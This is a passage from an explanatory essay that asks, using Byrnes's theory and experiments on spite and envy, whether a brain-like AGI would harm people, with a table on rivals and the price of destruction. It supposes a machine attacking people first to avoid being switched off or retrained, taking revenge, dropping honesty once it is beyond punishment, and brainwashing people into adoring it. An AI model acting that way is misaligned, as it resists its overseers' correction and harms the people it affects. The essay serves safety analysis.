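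Power also makes helping cheaper. A machine whose a is just above 0.001 would spend 1 dollar to give someone 1,000. The sign of the preference therefore matters more than its strength, and it is more often positive in people. When Slovak adults could pay to help or harm a passive partner, more than four times as many chose to help as to harm.

People also hold back when they could destroy others' payoffs for free, as most of the Czech and Slovak students did, but Hughes and colleagues' envious agents did not. A machine might inherit human rivalry without this restraint if the restraint comes from upbringing, or from a drive that its designers forgot to copy.

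The remaining step in the argument is that a machine too powerful to punish would have nothing to fear. Byrnes worries about this and writes a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest because they can always imagine getting caught, and thinks a superintelligent machine would eventually find plans without that risk. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their honesty, and can even care what a fictional character would think of them. Byrnes concludes that some good motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly.

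The experiments partly support both sides. Hiding who was responsible greatly increased destruction at Tilburg, where partners met again, but made no clear difference in the one-shot Czech and Slovak game, where most students spared their partners either way. None of these students had anything close to the power assumed in the argument.

### Reasons to expect less hostility

Fear of being attacked is one of the main reasons people destroy things. In Abbink and de Haan's game, nobody struck a partner who could not strike back. A machine that people could not harm would have no need to attack them first.

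The machine might not be so secure, though, since people could switch it off or retrain it. Like the players in Simunovic and colleagues' game, even a purely selfish machine could gain by attacking first. If an attack cost 1 and prevented a loss of 1,000, attacking would be worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss was more than one in a thousand. Removing spite would not remove this danger, because it does not depend on status instincts.

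People also commonly destroy others' payoffs in response to unfair treatment. If designers gave a machine a human sense of fairness and then made it work without pay, under rules it had no say in, it might feel wronged, though we don't know whether it would. If it did, it would have a motive for revenge, which counts as spite under Macé and colleagues' definition. A machine with no desire for money or free time would have less reason for resentment.

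A machine could also seek rank by improving itself, as some participants in the French experiment on status did. With many rivals, self-improvement has an advantage because it raises the machine's standing against all of them at once, while sabotage usually targets one at a time. A machine that could easily upgrade itself would have even less need to sabotage others. In the French experiment, however, medals and donkey hats increased sabotage but not self-improvement, so publicly ranking such machines could be unwise.

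A machine that wanted admiration would undermine its own goal by harming its admirers. Byrnes's pessimist instead imagines it brainwashing people into adoring it, then altering their brains so that they can adore it more. This could be catastrophic without any spite, since the machine would want people to feel pleasure whenever they thought of it.

Finally, designers might copy only the drives they want. Chimpanzees offer some evidence that this is possible, since they compete for rank but seem indifferent to whether a neighbour gets food they cannot have. Designers would also need a reason to be selective. Byrnes expects the people who build brain-like AGI to mostly dismiss the risk of extinction, and he has warned that competition could push developers to replace generous machines with selfish and ruthless ones.

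### Whom the machine would compare itself with

People do not compete with everyone. Abraham Tesser and colleagues reported in 1988 that being outperformed at something important to you is more threatening when the other person is close to you. A brain-like AGI might regard other AIs as its peers and hardly compare itself with people, just as few people envy birds for flying.

In Byrnes's theory, the answer depends partly on which beings set off the machine's detectors for its own kind. Designers could tune these detectors to human faces and voices. They could also choose whose approval the machine seeks, by using software that recognises particular people on video. If the machine grew up among other AIs, Byrnes says he has no idea whether it would later treat people as members of its group, as outsiders, or as objects to which its social instincts do not apply. In the last case, it would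 feel neither envy nor sympathy towards them.

Byrnes thinks people most want approval from those who can strongly affect their lives. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' admiration but barely cared that a four-year-old idolised him. A machine far more capable than people might come to care just as little what they think of it. It would then have little reason to compete with them for standing, but it would also lose the motive that Byrnes hopes will keep it honest.

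The number of rivals affects how much reason the machine has to harm any one of them. The Fehr–Schmidt condition for the poorest player at Warwick extends to a machine that is behind every one of m rivals. At price p, it gains by destroying a rival's wealth if

α > mp/(1 − mp)

and never gains if mp is 1 or more. The table shows how large its dislike of being behind would have to be.

| Price of destroying one unit | 1 rival | 5 rivals | 10 rivals | 100 rivals |
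|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | Never | Never |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.11 | Never |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With the average human α of 0.467, a machine would pay 10 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to its only rival, but not if it had five rivals. On this reasoning, a machine that compared itself with one competing AI would be more dangerous to that AI than a machine that compared itself with all of humanity would be to any one person. Having many rivals protects each of them less when destruction is cheaper, as the bottom row shows. The calculation also assumes that the machine would average over its rivals. A machine that fixated on whoever was in first place would behave more like one with a single rival.

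### Whether spite is a drive of its own

If spite has its own inborn circuit, designers could leave that circuit out. Byrnes once expected something like this and guessed that the circuit behind jealousy and schadenfreude had little overlap with the one behind compassion. His 2024 theory instead attributes compassion, spite and schadenfreude to the same circuit, so designers would have to control whether it produces compassion or the other two. The 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still treats spite as a product of inborn social reactions.

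Psychologists at Emory University divide these motives differently. Their review, described by Clark (2018), distinguishes three forms of schadenfreude, based on aggression, rivalry and justice, each with its own origins in childhood. If the three forms come from different mechanisms, fixing one friend-or-enemy setting might remove one and leave the others. The psychologists also see dehumanisation as common to all three. That does not fit well with Byrnes's circuit, which should produce indifference rather than pleasure when Ann stops seeing the sufferer as a person.

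Personality research raises a similar problem. One reply to Macé and colleagues cited a 2018 study of 1,261 people by Morten Moshagen and colleagues, in which spitefulness correlated with psychopathy at 0.74. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths, in the popular sense of the word, have unusually low arousal. In the formula, a low A weakens spite as much as compassion, so such people should be less spiteful than average. Byrnes thinks that some people diagnosed as antisocial mainly have trouble with anger, and psychopathy questionnaires may pick them up too, which could explain the correlation. But the correlation is still a reason to doubt that a machine designed to feel little sympathy would feel equally little spite.

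The third possibility is that people learn spite from simpler experiences, such as frustration and competition over things they want. Leaving a spite drive out of a machine would then offer less protection, because the machine could have the same experiences. Byrnes's account of envy is similar, but its last step still depends on an inborn reward for an enemy's suffering. If he is right, a machine with F fixed above zero could feel frustrated by another person's success without ever enjoying that person's failure.

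Byrnes also disagrees with Macé and colleagues about how long a learned taste for harm would last. Byrnes argues that in a brain-like system, which never stops learning, a desire fades unless the reward function keeps reinforcing it. Macé and colleagues expect a capable agent to protect the preferences it already has. Both could be right at different stages, since a machine might lose a taste for harm before it understood its own training, but protect one that lasted until then.

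Studies of people could help settle whether compassion and spite share a circuit. If they do, people who feel strongly for their friends should, other things equal, also take more pleasure in their enemies' misfortunes. Byrnes next plans to compare his theory with research on personality differences, which he thinks come largely from variation in the strength of people's innate drives.
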